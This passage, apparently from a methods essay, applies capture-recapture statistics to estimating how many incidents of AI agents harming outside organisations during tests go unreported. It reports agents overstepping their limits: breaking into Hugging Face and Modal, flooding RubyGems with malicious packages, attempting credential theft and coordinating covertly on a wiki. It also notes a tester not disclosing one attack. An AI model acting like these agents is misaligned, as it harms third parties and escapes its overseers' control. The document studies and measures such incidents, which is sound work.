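Researchers found more sites within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to an agent and had it search for the odd names and phrases that OpenAI's agents had used. Wiedermann-Möller belongs to a volunteer group that soon reported likely activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not identify the company behind most of them. Reuters compared the work of six individuals or groups. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had found 18 previously undisclosed sites, the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff had found at least 10, and Von Arx's group had counted 23.

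Multiple-systems estimation could be misleading here, because many of the investigators behind the six incomplete lists searched for the same strings of text from the same wiki. A site where the agents wrote in a different style would be missing from every list. Most of the investigators identified a common core of sites, and that large overlap would make the search look nearly complete when it wasn't. Some deleted pages are also gone for good, because DseWiki keeps every edit of more than 64 characters, while another affected site keeps only those over 100. Fortune (2026) reported that Vanderbilt University's traces survived because a public statistics page recorded the agents' requests. Searching the open web can't reveal an agent that enters a private system and leaves nothing in public, so it would not have found the Medicare breach.

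On 9 September Satter and Seetharaman also reported OpenAI's statement that its wider review had found no other incident as serious or as large as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach almost a month earlier, and it emailed the agency on 9 September, US time. The statement may well have been accurate, because the Medicare breach was much smaller, but a reporter who asked about other incidents that day did not learn of it.

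### When one report leads to another

Press reports about agents on other platforms led the Wikimedia Foundation's staff to search its own sites for signs of OpenAI's agents. The foundation published the findings on 5 October. Besides the edits and the failed attack on a note-taking tool, the staff found millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May, as Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation*. Wikimedia thus identified a possible cause about five months after the outage. Its technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, complained of "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity", according to Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*.

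Wikimedia searched its own records, whereas Services Australia read an email, but news coverage still influenced Wikimedia's search. It concentrated on OpenAI's agents because the reports had been about OpenAI, so it was less likely to find any visits by another company's agents. If other organisations search in the same way, the victims' list will focus on the same company as the press.

Press coverage of an incident that a tester has already announced is even less informative. An estimate depends on the chance that reporters would have found the incident without the announcement. Once Anthropic had published its July incidents, newspapers were nearly certain to write about them, however hard or easy they had been to find, so the articles don't show that reporters would have found the break-ins on their own.

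Databases built from news add more duplicate reports. The OECD's monitor lists the wiki case as *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), under the date the story broke. The AI-written summary dates the agents' activity to spring 2024, two years too early. Treating the entry as a separate discovery would count the researchers' find twice, and relying on the summary's date would exclude the case from a count for 2026.

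It is better to record how each source learned of an incident and credit every source that found it by its own means, even if it came second or third. Crediting only the first finder would leave no incident on two lists, and the method depends on that overlap. Under this rule, the press is credited with Google's incidents and Meta's, though probably with an insider's help, but with none of Anthropic's. Hugging Face stays on the victims' list, while Services Australia and the Philadelphia police come off it.

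Of the recorded cases, DseWiki comes closest to a real overlap between sources. The administrator noticed the messages, OpenAI's staff apparently found them in June, and the researchers found them later. There is no sign in the published accounts that any of the three tipped off another. But OpenAI announced nothing and the administrator made no known public report, so the case appeared on only one public list.

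Searches prompted by someone else's news, such as the ones Wikimedia ran in September and Anthropic ran in July, fall between the two. Excluding them would remove most of what testers have disclosed, so researchers would do better to keep them, mark them as prompted, and check how much the estimate changes without them.

Nobody has measured how strongly the four sources depend on one another. The directions in the table are judgements based on the cases above, and most of them would make an estimate too low.

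| Pair of sources | Likely direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and victims | Positive | Testers tell victims what happened, and a victim's public report can send testers back to their logs |
| Testers and bounty or security reports | Positive | Testers notify victims through the same inboxes that receive reports of flaws |
| Testers and journalists or researchers | Positive for coverage, negative for original finds | Reporters cover what testers announce, but dig for what testers withhold |
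| Victims and bounty or security reports | Positive | Both depend on an organisation having staff who watch its systems and read reports |
| Victims and journalists or researchers | Positive | News prompts victims to search, and reporters cover what victims announce |
| Bounty or security reports and journalists or researchers | Negative, at least at first | Confidentiality terms stop finders from talking until the company agrees |

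## Matching reports of the same event

Even if the four sources were independent, researchers would have to work out which entries on different lists describe the same incident, a task statisticians call record linkage. Researchers may fail to notice that two reports describe one incident and count it twice (a missed match), or merge reports of two different incidents into one (a false match).

### The cost of errors

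Suppose testers list 40 incidents, victims list 20, and 10 incidents are on both lists. The pond formula gives an estimate of 40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80 incidents in total. The table shows how the estimate changes if researchers miss three of the ten true matches, or find all ten but add two false ones.

| Matches | Different incidents seen | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 50 | 80 | 30 |
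| 7 (three missed) | 53 | 114 | 61 |
| 12 (two false) | 48 | 67 | 19 |

The three missed matches double the unseen count. Matching errors change the estimate even more when the lists are short. With lists of 8 and 5 and two true matches, the estimated total is 20, and missing one match raises it to 40. Public lists of agent test incidents are short, and few incidents appear on two of them independently, so one wrong match decision could change the estimate greatly.

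### How record linkage works

Researchers begin by cleaning the lists. They convert dates to one time zone, use one spelling for each company and model, and record separately when an incident happened, when someone discovered it and when it became public. They also remove duplicates within each list.

Next, researchers choose which pairs of reports to compare. A person could check all 800 pairs from lists of 40 and 20 by hand, but 40 agent tests and 5,000 break-in reports would produce 200,000 pairs. Researchers therefore compare only plausible pairs, such as incidents less than a month apart. A wrong date may exclude a true match, so they usually repeat the search with a different rule, such as the same target in any month.

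They then score each pair. The standard method comes from *A Theory for Record Linkage*, published in 1969 by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. For each field, it divides the chance that two reports of the same incident agree by the chance that reports of different incidents agree. This ratio is the weight of the evidence. The percentages below are invented to show the calculation.

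| Field | Agreement if same incident | Agreement if different incidents | Factor if it agrees | Factor if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date (within a week) | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 |
| Target | 90% | 1% | 90 | 0.10 |
| Model (same developer) | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Kind of effect | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |

A pair that agrees on everything scores 8 × 90 × 1.8 × 2 = 2,592. Only 10 of the 800 pairs are true matches, so the odds start at 1 to 79. Multiplying them by 2,592 gives about 33 to 1, or a 97 per cent chance that the reports describe the same incident. If one report leaves out the target's name, the factor of 90 is dropped, which lowers the score to 28.8 and the chance to 27 per cent.

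Multiplying the factors assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently, which is doubtful here. Incidents from Irregular's misconfigured environments had the same cause and often similar effects, so reports of two different incidents can agree on several fields at once. Researchers usually estimate the percentages from thousands of pairs. With a few dozen incidents, they would have to guess the percentages and should try several sets of guesses.

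In the Fellegi-Sunter model, pairs that score above an upper threshold count as matches, pairs that score below a lower threshold do not, and a person reviews the rest. Even a careful reviewer will sometimes be unsure, and a yes-or-no decision doesn't record that doubt. Bayesian methods preserve it by producing many plausible sets of matches, each appearing in proportion to its probability. In a 2018 paper on killings in El Salvador's civil war, Mauricio Sadinle estimated the population size from each such set and averaged the results. Andrea Tancredi and Brunero Liseo had put the matching and the population size into a single model in 2011. If the example had eight certain matches and four pairs that were each as likely as not to match, the estimated total could range from 67 to 100, before allowing for other sources of error.

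### Unnamed victims and similar incidents

The target is the most informative field in the example, but it is also the field testers most often withhold. Google and Meta did not name the companies their models broke into. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face case refers to another affected service only as "Organization 1". AISI replaced people's names with labels such as "PERSON_C". Only the press identified the State Department as the recipient of the visa applications from Anthropic's agents. Testers have good reasons to protect victims this way, but if Organization 1 published its own account, an outsider could not match it to OpenAI's report by name.

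Similar incidents are easy to confuse when reports omit names. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported a mix-up at Irregular between a fictional target and a real domain of the same name. The two accounts might concern the same website. If its owner reported a single break-in, researchers would not know which account to match it with.

Dates can also be misleading. Willison notes that agents began editing Wikipedia's practice pages around 12 May, a day after their first test edits on the German wiki, and guesses that the same or a similar group was responsible. Agents were also flooding RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby packages, on those two days. The three cases affected different organisations, but the definition used here would count a single run only once, even if it reached more than one of them. The public evidence can't show whether that happened.

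### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found their match

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's alert flagged activity inside its research systems, but nothing connected that activity to Hugging Face. The two cases appeared to have different targets and to have happened about a week apart.

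On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an account at Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because an intruder had taken them. The shared credentials alone didn't prove that both companies had found the same intrusion, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of an OpenAI server. Unrelated intrusions would almost never have the credentials, the account and the server name in common.

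These details were far more useful than a date or a type of harm, but each company had only its own half of them until they talked to each other. Outside researchers would have had none of them, and no shared incident identifier to use instead.

The same report describes two incidents that the method could wrongly match. In May, during other work, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and on 26 May they created a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. The two incidents have the same developer, target and kind of effect, and differ only in date. With the invented percentages above, the method would give such a pair a 48 per cent chance of being a match, although OpenAI considers the incidents separate.

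The opposite mistake is to count one incident as two. OpenAI treats the attack on an application at Modal as part of the Hugging Face case, because agents used the application to reach Hugging Face. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the Modal attack a "second" incident in its headline. Under the definition used here, the attack belongs with the Hugging Face case, but a researcher who worked from headlines would count it separately.

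### The attack on RubyGems

RubyGems recorded an attack in May without knowing who was behind it. On 12 May it stopped accepting new users, and Maciej Mensfeld of its security team announced that the attack involved hundreds of malicious packages. Sign-ups reopened four days later.

Reports from the time disagree even about the target. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* says it was RubyGems' own engineers and staff. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* says it was mainly Mend.io, a security company. The confusion probably comes from Mensfeld's post, which said the packages were "mostly targeting us". Mensfeld also works for Mend.io, so "us" could mean either organization.

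Matching reports by the size of the attack works no better. RubyGems removed more than 500 packages, outside researchers later counted over 2,000, and Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* describes "tens of thousands". The security company Socket used the name GemStuffer for a group of more than 150 packages that were collecting data from British council websites. Someone compiling a list in May could easily have entered the RubyGems attack and GemStuffer as two incidents. They could also have wrongly matched the RubyGems attack with one on npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, that happened at the same time but was unrelated, according to Risky Bulletin.

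On 11 September, Sydney Von Arx, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who had all worked on the DseWiki report, attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) describes their evidence. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as their author, and 1,397 mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Agents that uploaded packages in June had also tried to retrieve 49 of the same files as the wiki agents.

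*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers call this evidence circumstantial. Anyone can put "oai" in a package's name or use a public web-reading service. The 49 files are much harder to explain as coincidence, but they connect the wiki to the 83 packages uploaded on 18 June, not directly to the flood in May. The May agents sought different files, mostly from British local government, but used the same methods. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) identifies the similarity to the wiki agents as the most convincing clue, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

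OpenAI then confirmed part of the account. In a Reuters report that KSL published as *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, a spokesperson said OpenAI's agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, carry out "benign tasks" and retrieve public information. This makes it very likely that the attribution is broadly right. But the spokesperson did not say how many of the packages were OpenAI's, or address the researchers' finding that agents had tried to steal users' credentials. RubyGems says it can't tell who wrote the packages. A careful researcher would therefore accept the match but leave open whether the uploads in May and June came from one test or several, and so whether they count as one incident or more.

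*OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the researchers also understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community it was responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations, that OpenAI failed to find the attack in its logs or that it found the attack and kept quiet. Outsiders can't tell which is right, but the difference matters for an estimate because the incident was missing from OpenAI's internal list in the first case and only from the public list in the second.

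### Attacks with no known author

For four months, nobody outside OpenAI could tell that the attack RubyGems reported was not an ordinary cyberattack. Most attacks that victims report are ordinary, so researchers must decide which reports belong on the victims' list before they can match them. Accepting a victim's report only once a tester has confirmed responsibility would ruin the estimate, even though this rule might seem cautious.

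In the example, 10 of the victims' 20 incidents are also on the testers' list. If researchers discard the other 10 because no tester has claimed them, only the 10 matches remain on the victims' list. The formula then gives 40 × 10 ÷ 10 = 40, which implies that the testers' list is complete, even though the two original lists together contained 50 different incidents.

Accepting every unexplained attack would cause an equally serious error in the opposite direction, because crimes by human hackers would add to the victims' list without adding any matches. Researchers need evidence from the attack itself, such as the files that linked the June packages to the wiki, but few victims will have evidence that distinctive.

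### Duplicates within one list

A list can also contain the same incident more than once. Adding four duplicates to the testers' list of 40 would raise the estimate from 80 to 44 × 20 ÷ 10 = 88 if they matched nothing on the victims' list. But if the duplicates repeated incidents that victims had also reported, and researchers counted each copy as another match, the estimate would fall to 44 × 20 ÷ 14, or about 63.

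The two entries for Meta's case in the OECD's monitor show how a simple check can miss duplicates. On 7 August, one entry named Irregular and the model, Muse Spark 1.1, and classed the harm as economic or property damage. The other named neither and classed the harm as reputational. The entries also classified the AI system's task differently. A program that required the model and the effect to match would keep both entries, though a person would probably recognise the same case and merge them.

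The AI Incident Database is less prone to this problem because it stores news articles as separate reports, and its editors group those about the same event under one incident number. Researchers would still have to check the groups against their own definition of an event, because an editor could reasonably put Irregular's cases at several labs under one number or give each lab its own.

Security databases can produce far more duplicates, because they often list pieces of malicious software instead of attacks. OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026) covers a single RubyGems package with "oai" in its name. OffSeq's *Malicious code in oaiex4149420 (RubyGems)* covers another package, numbered MAL-2026-8182, which The Hacker News lists as part of the campaign. If each of the more than 2,000 packages had its own record, one incident could produce over 2,000 entries. The dates would also be wrong, since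 the OSV record dates from 7 July, almost three weeks after the last known upload.

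## Estimating the total from two lists

Once researchers have matched two lists and removed the duplicates, they can count the incidents on the first list only, on the second list only, and on both. From these counts they can estimate how many incidents are on neither list. The estimate can be far too low or far too high, and researchers can't tell which from two lists alone.

### The formula

In the matching example, 10 of the victims' 20 incidents were also on the testers' list of 40. If those 20 are typical, the testers had found half of all incidents, so the total is 80. Starting from the other list gives the same answer, because the victims reported a quarter of the testers' incidents, and 20 is a quarter of 80. In general:

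total = first list × second list ÷ overlap

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on deaths in Gaza, derives the formula from capture probabilities, the chances that an incident appears on each list. If there are N incidents, these are about 40 ÷ N for the testers' list and 20 ÷ N for the victims' list. When the lists are independent, the expected overlap is N times the product of the two probabilities, or 800 ÷ N. Setting this equal to the observed overlap of 10 gives N = 80.

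*Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations*, a guide for ecologists, traces the idea to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1662. The Danish biologist C.G.J. Petersen brought it to fisheries in 1896, after realising that the tags biologists used to follow fish could also help count them. *Lincoln estimates of mallard (Anas platyrhynchos) abundance in North America* describes a version that F.C. Lincoln proposed for North American ducks in 1930. If hunters shoot a tenth of the ducks that carry leg bands, they have probably shot a tenth of all ducks, so the population is ten times the number shot. Some hunters don't report the bands they find, which has the same effect as a missed match.

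In 1949, C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming applied the method to records of births and deaths in an area near Calcutta. Herzog summarises their study in *Applications of Capture-Recapture Methods*. For 1946, the local registrar recorded 866 deaths and interviewers who visited every house found 860, but only 439 deaths were on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 1,696 deaths, of which about 409 were on neither list.

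### Small overlaps and chance

With short lists, the formula tends to give too high a total. Dividing by a slightly smaller overlap raises the estimate more than dividing by a slightly larger one lowers it. For lists of 40 and 20, an overlap of 9 gives 89, which is 9 too many, while an overlap of 11 gives 73, which is 7 too few. In 1951 the statistician D.G. Chapman proposed a correction:

total = (a + 1) × (b + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

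Here a and b are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. The estimate in the example becomes 41 × 21 ÷ 11 − 1, or about 77. According to *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations*, the correction removes nearly all of the bias if the overlap is at least seven.

The usual measure of how much chance affects Chapman's estimate is its variance:

variance = (a + 1) × (b + 1) × (a − m) × (b − m) ÷ [(m + 1)² × (m + 2)]

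In the example, the variance is 41 × 21 × 30 × 10 ÷ (121 × 12), or about 178. Its square root, 13.3, is the standard error. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 51 to 103. The lower end is barely above the 50 incidents already on the lists.

This interval is still unreliable because it assumes that errors in both directions are equally large. The ecologists' guide uses such approximations only when more than 50 entries appear on both lists. For smaller overlaps, it starts from the share of one list that is also on the other, which is 10 of 20 here. A standard calculation puts the true share between 30 and 70 per cent, which puts the total between 57 and 134.

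A larger overlap narrows the range. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) compares two automated searches of 2,000 prediction markets. One flagged 49 markets and the other 56, with 30 in common. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 91 markets, with an interval of 78 to 104. The interval extends about 15 per cent either way, compared with 34 per cent for the lists of 40 and 20 incidents.

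Herzog also describes an experiment in which researchers knew the true total. They put about 2,000 weevils in a box of wheat, marked 498 of them, and a week later drew 110, of which 20 had marks. The uncorrected formula gives 2,739, which is 37 per cent too high. Chapman's correction lowers this only to 2,637, but its interval of roughly 1,670 to 3,610 includes the true number. Such intervals allow only for chance, so they don't widen if the lists themselves are unsuitable.

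### The four assumptions

The estimate depends on four assumptions, and two lists allow researchers to check only some of them.

| Assumption | What it requires | Can researchers check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed population | Both lists draw on the same set of incidents | Mostly, from the dates |
| Perfect matching | Researchers find every true match and no false ones | Partly, if the reports have enough detail |
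| Independence | Being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other | No |
| Equal capture probability on at least one list | Every incident has the same chance of being on that list | Partly, for traits that the lists record |

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* illustrates these checks. The researchers could assume a closed population, because deaths can't leave it. They could barely assess the matching, because one database had strict anonymity rules. To look for unequal capture, they compared the two lists by sex, age, season, place and region. Their only argument for independence was that different organisations had compiled the lists. Researchers counting agent tests that harm outsiders would also struggle to assess matching when victims are unnamed, and their argument for independence would be weaker, because labs, victims and reporters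 often learn of incidents from one another.

Many descriptions of the method require every incident to have the same chance of appearing on a given list, for both lists, but *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020) points out that only one list has to meet this condition. If reporters were equally likely to find any incident, their list would be a fair sample of all incidents. The share of incidents on their list that labs had also disclosed would then be a good estimate of the share of all incidents that labs disclosed, even if labs mostly disclosed severe cases.

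### When severe incidents are easier to find

Labs are probably more likely to disclose severe incidents than minor ones, and reporters are probably more likely to find them. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 20 severe and 80 minor. Labs disclose 80 per cent of the severe ones and 30 per cent of the minor ones. Reporters independently find 60 per cent of the severe ones and 5 per cent of the minor ones. The table shows averages, so some of the overlaps are fractions.

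| | Severe | Minor | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| On the labs' list | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| On the press list | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| On both lists | 9.6 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Two-list estimate | 20 | 80 | 59 |

The formula gives 40 × 16 ÷ 10.8, or about 59, when applied to all the incidents together, but the true total is 100. Three-quarters of the incidents on the press list are severe, compared with a fifth of all incidents. Because labs disclose most severe incidents, about two-thirds of the press list is also on the labs' list. The formula therefore treats the labs as having disclosed two-thirds of all incidents, when they disclosed 40 per cent.

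If reporters found 16 per cent of incidents regardless of severity, they would still list 16. The expected overlap would fall to 6.4, and the formula would give exactly 100, even though labs still favoured severe cases.

### When the overlap is too small

Negative dependence between the lists makes the estimate too high. Suppose that labs disclose their 40 incidents to a shared register but ask the victims to sign confidentiality agreements. Reporters hear little about these cases and spend their time on others. They still find 16 incidents, but only 4 of them are on the labs' list. The estimate is now 40 × 16 ÷ 4, or 160, although there are still only 100 incidents.

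*Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle, 2019) describes a similar problem faced by investigators of killings in Guatemala's civil war. One project collected testimony in Catholic communities. Another, run by groups mostly associated with the political left, collected it in communities that had supported the guerrillas. People who trusted one project were less likely to talk to the other, so the overlap between the two lists was too small.

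Differences between cases can therefore make the estimate too low, if cases that are more likely to appear on one list are also more likely to appear on the other, or too high, if they are less likely to. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives an example of two lists that mostly cover different regions. Each contains half the population, but only 18 per cent of the people on one list are also on the other. The formula would give 278 people for every 100 who exist, even though the lists are independent within each region. Incident lists could have the same problem if, for instance, one mostly covered large labs and the other small evaluators.

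### Why the counts can't settle it

In the confidentiality example, an observer who sees only the counts knows that 36 incidents are on the labs' list only, 12 on the press list only, and 4 on both. Of the incidents on the labs' list, 4 reached the press and 36 did not, so the odds of reaching the press were 1 to 9. Of the incidents missing from the labs' list, 12 reached the press, but the observer doesn't know how many did not.

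If the lists are independent, the odds are the same in both groups, so the 12 incidents imply 108 that reached neither list and a total of 160. But if confidentiality agreements kept the labs' incidents out of the press, the odds for the other incidents might be better, say 1 to 4, which gives 48 unseen incidents and a total of 100. If severe incidents tend to reach both lists, the odds for the others might be only 1 to 36, which gives 432 unseen incidents and a total of 484. All three assumptions fit the observed counts perfectly, so no statistical test on those counts can distinguish between them.

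Estimating the total requires an assumption about how unseen cases relate to seen ones. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, call this an identifying assumption and say it can't be tested. They argue that researchers who can't justify one from what they know about the data should not publish an estimate. A less drastic option is to publish a separate estimate for each of several plausible assumptions.

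Estimating the total from two lists works well when the overlap is large. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, compared The Guardian's database of people killed by US police in 2015, built from news reports, with official death records. They put 599 deaths in The Guardian's list only, 36 in the official records only, and 487 in both. Assuming the lists were independent, they estimated that both had missed 44 deaths, for a total of 1,166. When they instead assumed strong positive dependence, using the highest value from earlier studies of killings, a figure from Syria, the total rose only to 1,233.

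The assumption multiplied the unseen count by about 2.5, but few deaths were unseen, because the newspaper had 93 per cent of the deaths in the official records. With the lists of 40 and 16 incidents and an overlap of 4, the same adjustment would raise the total from 160 to more than 320. An estimate for agent tests would probably be closer to this second case, because so few incidents appear independently on two public lists.

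### An overlap of zero or one

If no incident is on both lists, the basic formula requires dividing by zero. *Investigating the free-roaming dog population and gastrointestinal parasite diversity in Tulúm, México* could give no estimate for one survey route because none of the dogs seen there in the first half of the survey were seen again in the second.

Chapman's formula always produces an estimate, but the estimate is unreliable when the two lists share very few incidents. The table adds Chapman's estimates to the earlier example with lists of 8 and 5 incidents.

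| Overlap | Different incidents seen | Basic estimate | Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 20 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 40 | 26 |
| 0 | 13 | None | 53 |

With lists of this length, Chapman's formula can never give more than 53. If there were 500 incidents, two independent lists this short would almost always have no overlap, and the formula would still give 53. The 95 per cent interval runs from below zero to 117, so it doesn't help either.

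Zero overlap is better evidence for a minimum number of incidents. If there were only 19 incidents, independent lists of 8 and 5 would have none in common about 4 per cent of the time, and with fewer incidents the chance would be lower. Finding no overlap therefore suggests at least 20 incidents, if the assumptions hold, but it sets no upper limit.

A usefully precise estimate requires lists that cover much of the population. *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations* recommends samples such as 15 and 10 to get within 25 per cent of a true total of 20 with 95 per cent confidence. Researchers with lists that complete would already know about most of the incidents.

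### Splitting the lists

Sekar and Deming proposed the main remedy for unequal capture, now called stratification. Researchers divide the cases into groups whose members are about equally easy to find, estimate each group separately and add the results. In the severity example, this gives 16 × 12 ÷ 9.6 = 20 severe incidents and 24 × 4 ÷ 1.2 = 80 minor ones, which add up to the true total of 100.

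Researchers have used many traits to form such groups. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries*, which compares police and hospital records in Malawi, separates crashes that killed or injured one or two people from those that killed or injured more. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues report that a study of political killings in Peru divided the country into 59 areas. For agent tests, obvious choices are severity and whether the affected organisation has its own security staff.

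But if short lists are split into too many groups, the added error from chance outweighs the bias that splitting removes. In the example, the lists have 24 and 4 minor incidents, with an expected overlap of 1.2. There is about a 30 per cent chance that no minor incident is on both lists, which leaves that group without an estimate. One match gives an estimate of 96, and two give 48. Splitting by security staff as well would spread an overlap of about 11 across four groups, an average of fewer than three matches each.

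The French study of homeless deaths split its data only by traits on which the two lists clearly differed. This avoids creating unnecessary groups, but when the lists are short, a real difference can easily be mistaken for chance. Researchers also need to know the trait for every incident on either list, which is difficult for severity because early announcements are a poor guide to it.

Stratification doesn't help if an incident's inclusion on one list directly affects whether it appears on the other. For example, confidentiality agreements could keep both severe and minor incidents out of the press, so the estimate for each group would still be too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that researchers need at least three sources to assess such dependence, but only one of the studies it reviewed had used three.

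## Estimating the total from three or more lists

A third list reveals some of the incidents that the first two both missed. The press list, for example, may include incidents that no lab disclosed and no victim reported. Within that list, researchers can check whether labs tend to disclose the same incidents that victims report, and adjust their estimate accordingly.

In the severity example, the two-list formula gave 59 incidents instead of 100. Suppose victims also report half of the 20 severe incidents and a tenth of the 80 minor ones, and that within each group the three lists are independent. A three-list estimate that allows for dependence between every pair of lists gives about 107, which is much closer to the true total, and researchers don't need to know which incidents were severe to calculate it. But with three lists, researchers still can't check for one kind of dependence, and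 the estimated total can change greatly depending on it.

### Seven counts and one gap

Suppose labs, victims and the press together record 72 incidents. Each incident has one of seven patterns, and the unseen incidents have the eighth.

| Labs (A) | Victims (B) | Press (C) | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
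| Yes | No | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | No | 12 |
| No | No | Yes | 15 |
| No | No | No | ? |

Victims reported 5 of the 26 incidents on the press list. Labs disclosed 2 of those 5, so the odds of disclosure were 2 to 3. Labs disclosed 6 of the other 21, so the odds were 6 to 15. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.67, which means labs were somewhat more likely to disclose an incident if its victim had reported it.

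Now suppose the same ratio holds among the incidents that the press missed. Victims reported 16 of these, and labs disclosed 4 of the 16, so the odds of disclosure are 1 to 3. For incidents that victims did not report, the odds must be 1.67 times lower, or 1 to 5. Labs disclosed 30 such incidents, so they did not disclose 150, and those 150 are on no list. Adding the 72 incidents on at least one list gives a total of 222.

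### The log-linear model

Statisticians usually do this calculation with a log-linear model, which Stephen Fienberg adapted to multiple lists in 1972. *Discrete Multivariate Analysis*, a 1975 textbook by Yvonne Bishop, Fienberg and Paul Holland, also covers it. The model expresses the expected count for each pattern as a product of factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(expected count) = u + u(A) + u(B) + u(C) + u(AB) + u(AC) + u(BC) + u(ABC)

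The first term applies to every pattern, and each other term applies only if the incident is on all the lists named in its brackets.

| Term | What it describes | Factor in the example |
|---|---|---|
| u | Number of incidents on no list | 150 |
| u(A) | Incidents on the labs' list only, relative to those on no list | 0.2 |
| u(B) | The same for the victims' list | 0.08 |
| u(C) | The same for the press list | 0.1 |
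| u(AB) | How much more often labs and victims share an incident than they would if independent | 1.67 |
| u(AC) | The same for labs and the press | 2 |
| u(BC) | The same for victims and the press | 2.5 |
| u(ABC) | How much the dependence between two lists changes when an incident is also on the third | 1 (assumed) |

The expected number of incidents on only the labs' list is 150 × 0.2 = 30. For incidents on the labs' and victims' lists but not in the press, it is 150 × 0.2 × 0.08 × 1.67 = 4. Multiplying all the factors gives 2 incidents on all three lists.

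The model has eight terms, but researchers have only seven counts, so they have to fix one term by assumption. They usually leave out the three-way term, u(ABC), which sets its factor to 1. *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* (2025) describes the same problem with two lists, where there are four terms and three counts, and dropping the term for the pair gives the pond formula. With a third list, researchers therefore no longer have to assume that two lists are independent. They can make the weaker assumption that the dependence between the two is equally strong whether or not the third list includes the incident.

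Without the three-way term, the unseen count has a short formula:

unseen = (all three × A only × B only × C only) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

In the example, the estimated unseen count is (2 × 30 × 12 × 15) ÷ (4 × 6 × 3) = 150. This estimate is proportional to the smallest count, the two incidents on all three lists. One more such incident would raise the estimated total from 222 to 298, and one fewer would lower it to 146. With none, the formula would give an unseen count of zero. A rough 95 per cent interval for the unseen count runs from about 14 to about 1,570.

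### Choosing which dependences to include

Researchers can make the estimate more stable by also leaving out some of the terms for pairs. If the press list is independent of the other two, the press misses the same share of incidents whether or not they appear on those lists. The labs' and victims' lists together contain 57 incidents, of which the press found 11 and missed 46. Since 15 incidents were found only by the press, the estimate of those nobody found is 15 × 46 ÷ 11, or about 63. If instead the labs' and victims' lists are independent of each other, both among the incidents the press covered and among those it missed, the estimate is 30 × 12 ÷ 4 = 90.

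With three pairs, there are eight possible models. A common way to compare them is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of two points per term to a measure of misfit, so lower scores are better.

| Dependences in the model | Estimated total | AIC above the best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 0 |
| Labs–victims | 135 | 1.9 |
| Labs–press | 140 | 2.0 |
| Victims–press | 147 | 1.5 |
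| Labs–victims, labs–press | 132 | 3.9 |
| Labs–victims, victims–press | 147 | 3.5 |
| Labs–press, victims–press | 162 | 3.4 |
| All three pairs | 222 | 5.1 |

The model with no dependence has the best score, but this is poor evidence that the lists are independent. All eight models fit the seven counts well, so the penalty for extra terms determines the ranking. With only 72 incidents, even fairly strong dependence could be mistaken for chance.

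Averaging the models makes the estimate depend less on a single choice of model, but it doesn't solve this problem. Weighting them by AIC in the usual way gives a total of about 144, because the model with all three pairs receives less than 3 per cent of the weight. David Madigan and Jeremy York proposed a Bayesian form of averaging in 1997. Both forms leave out the three-way term if every model in the set does.

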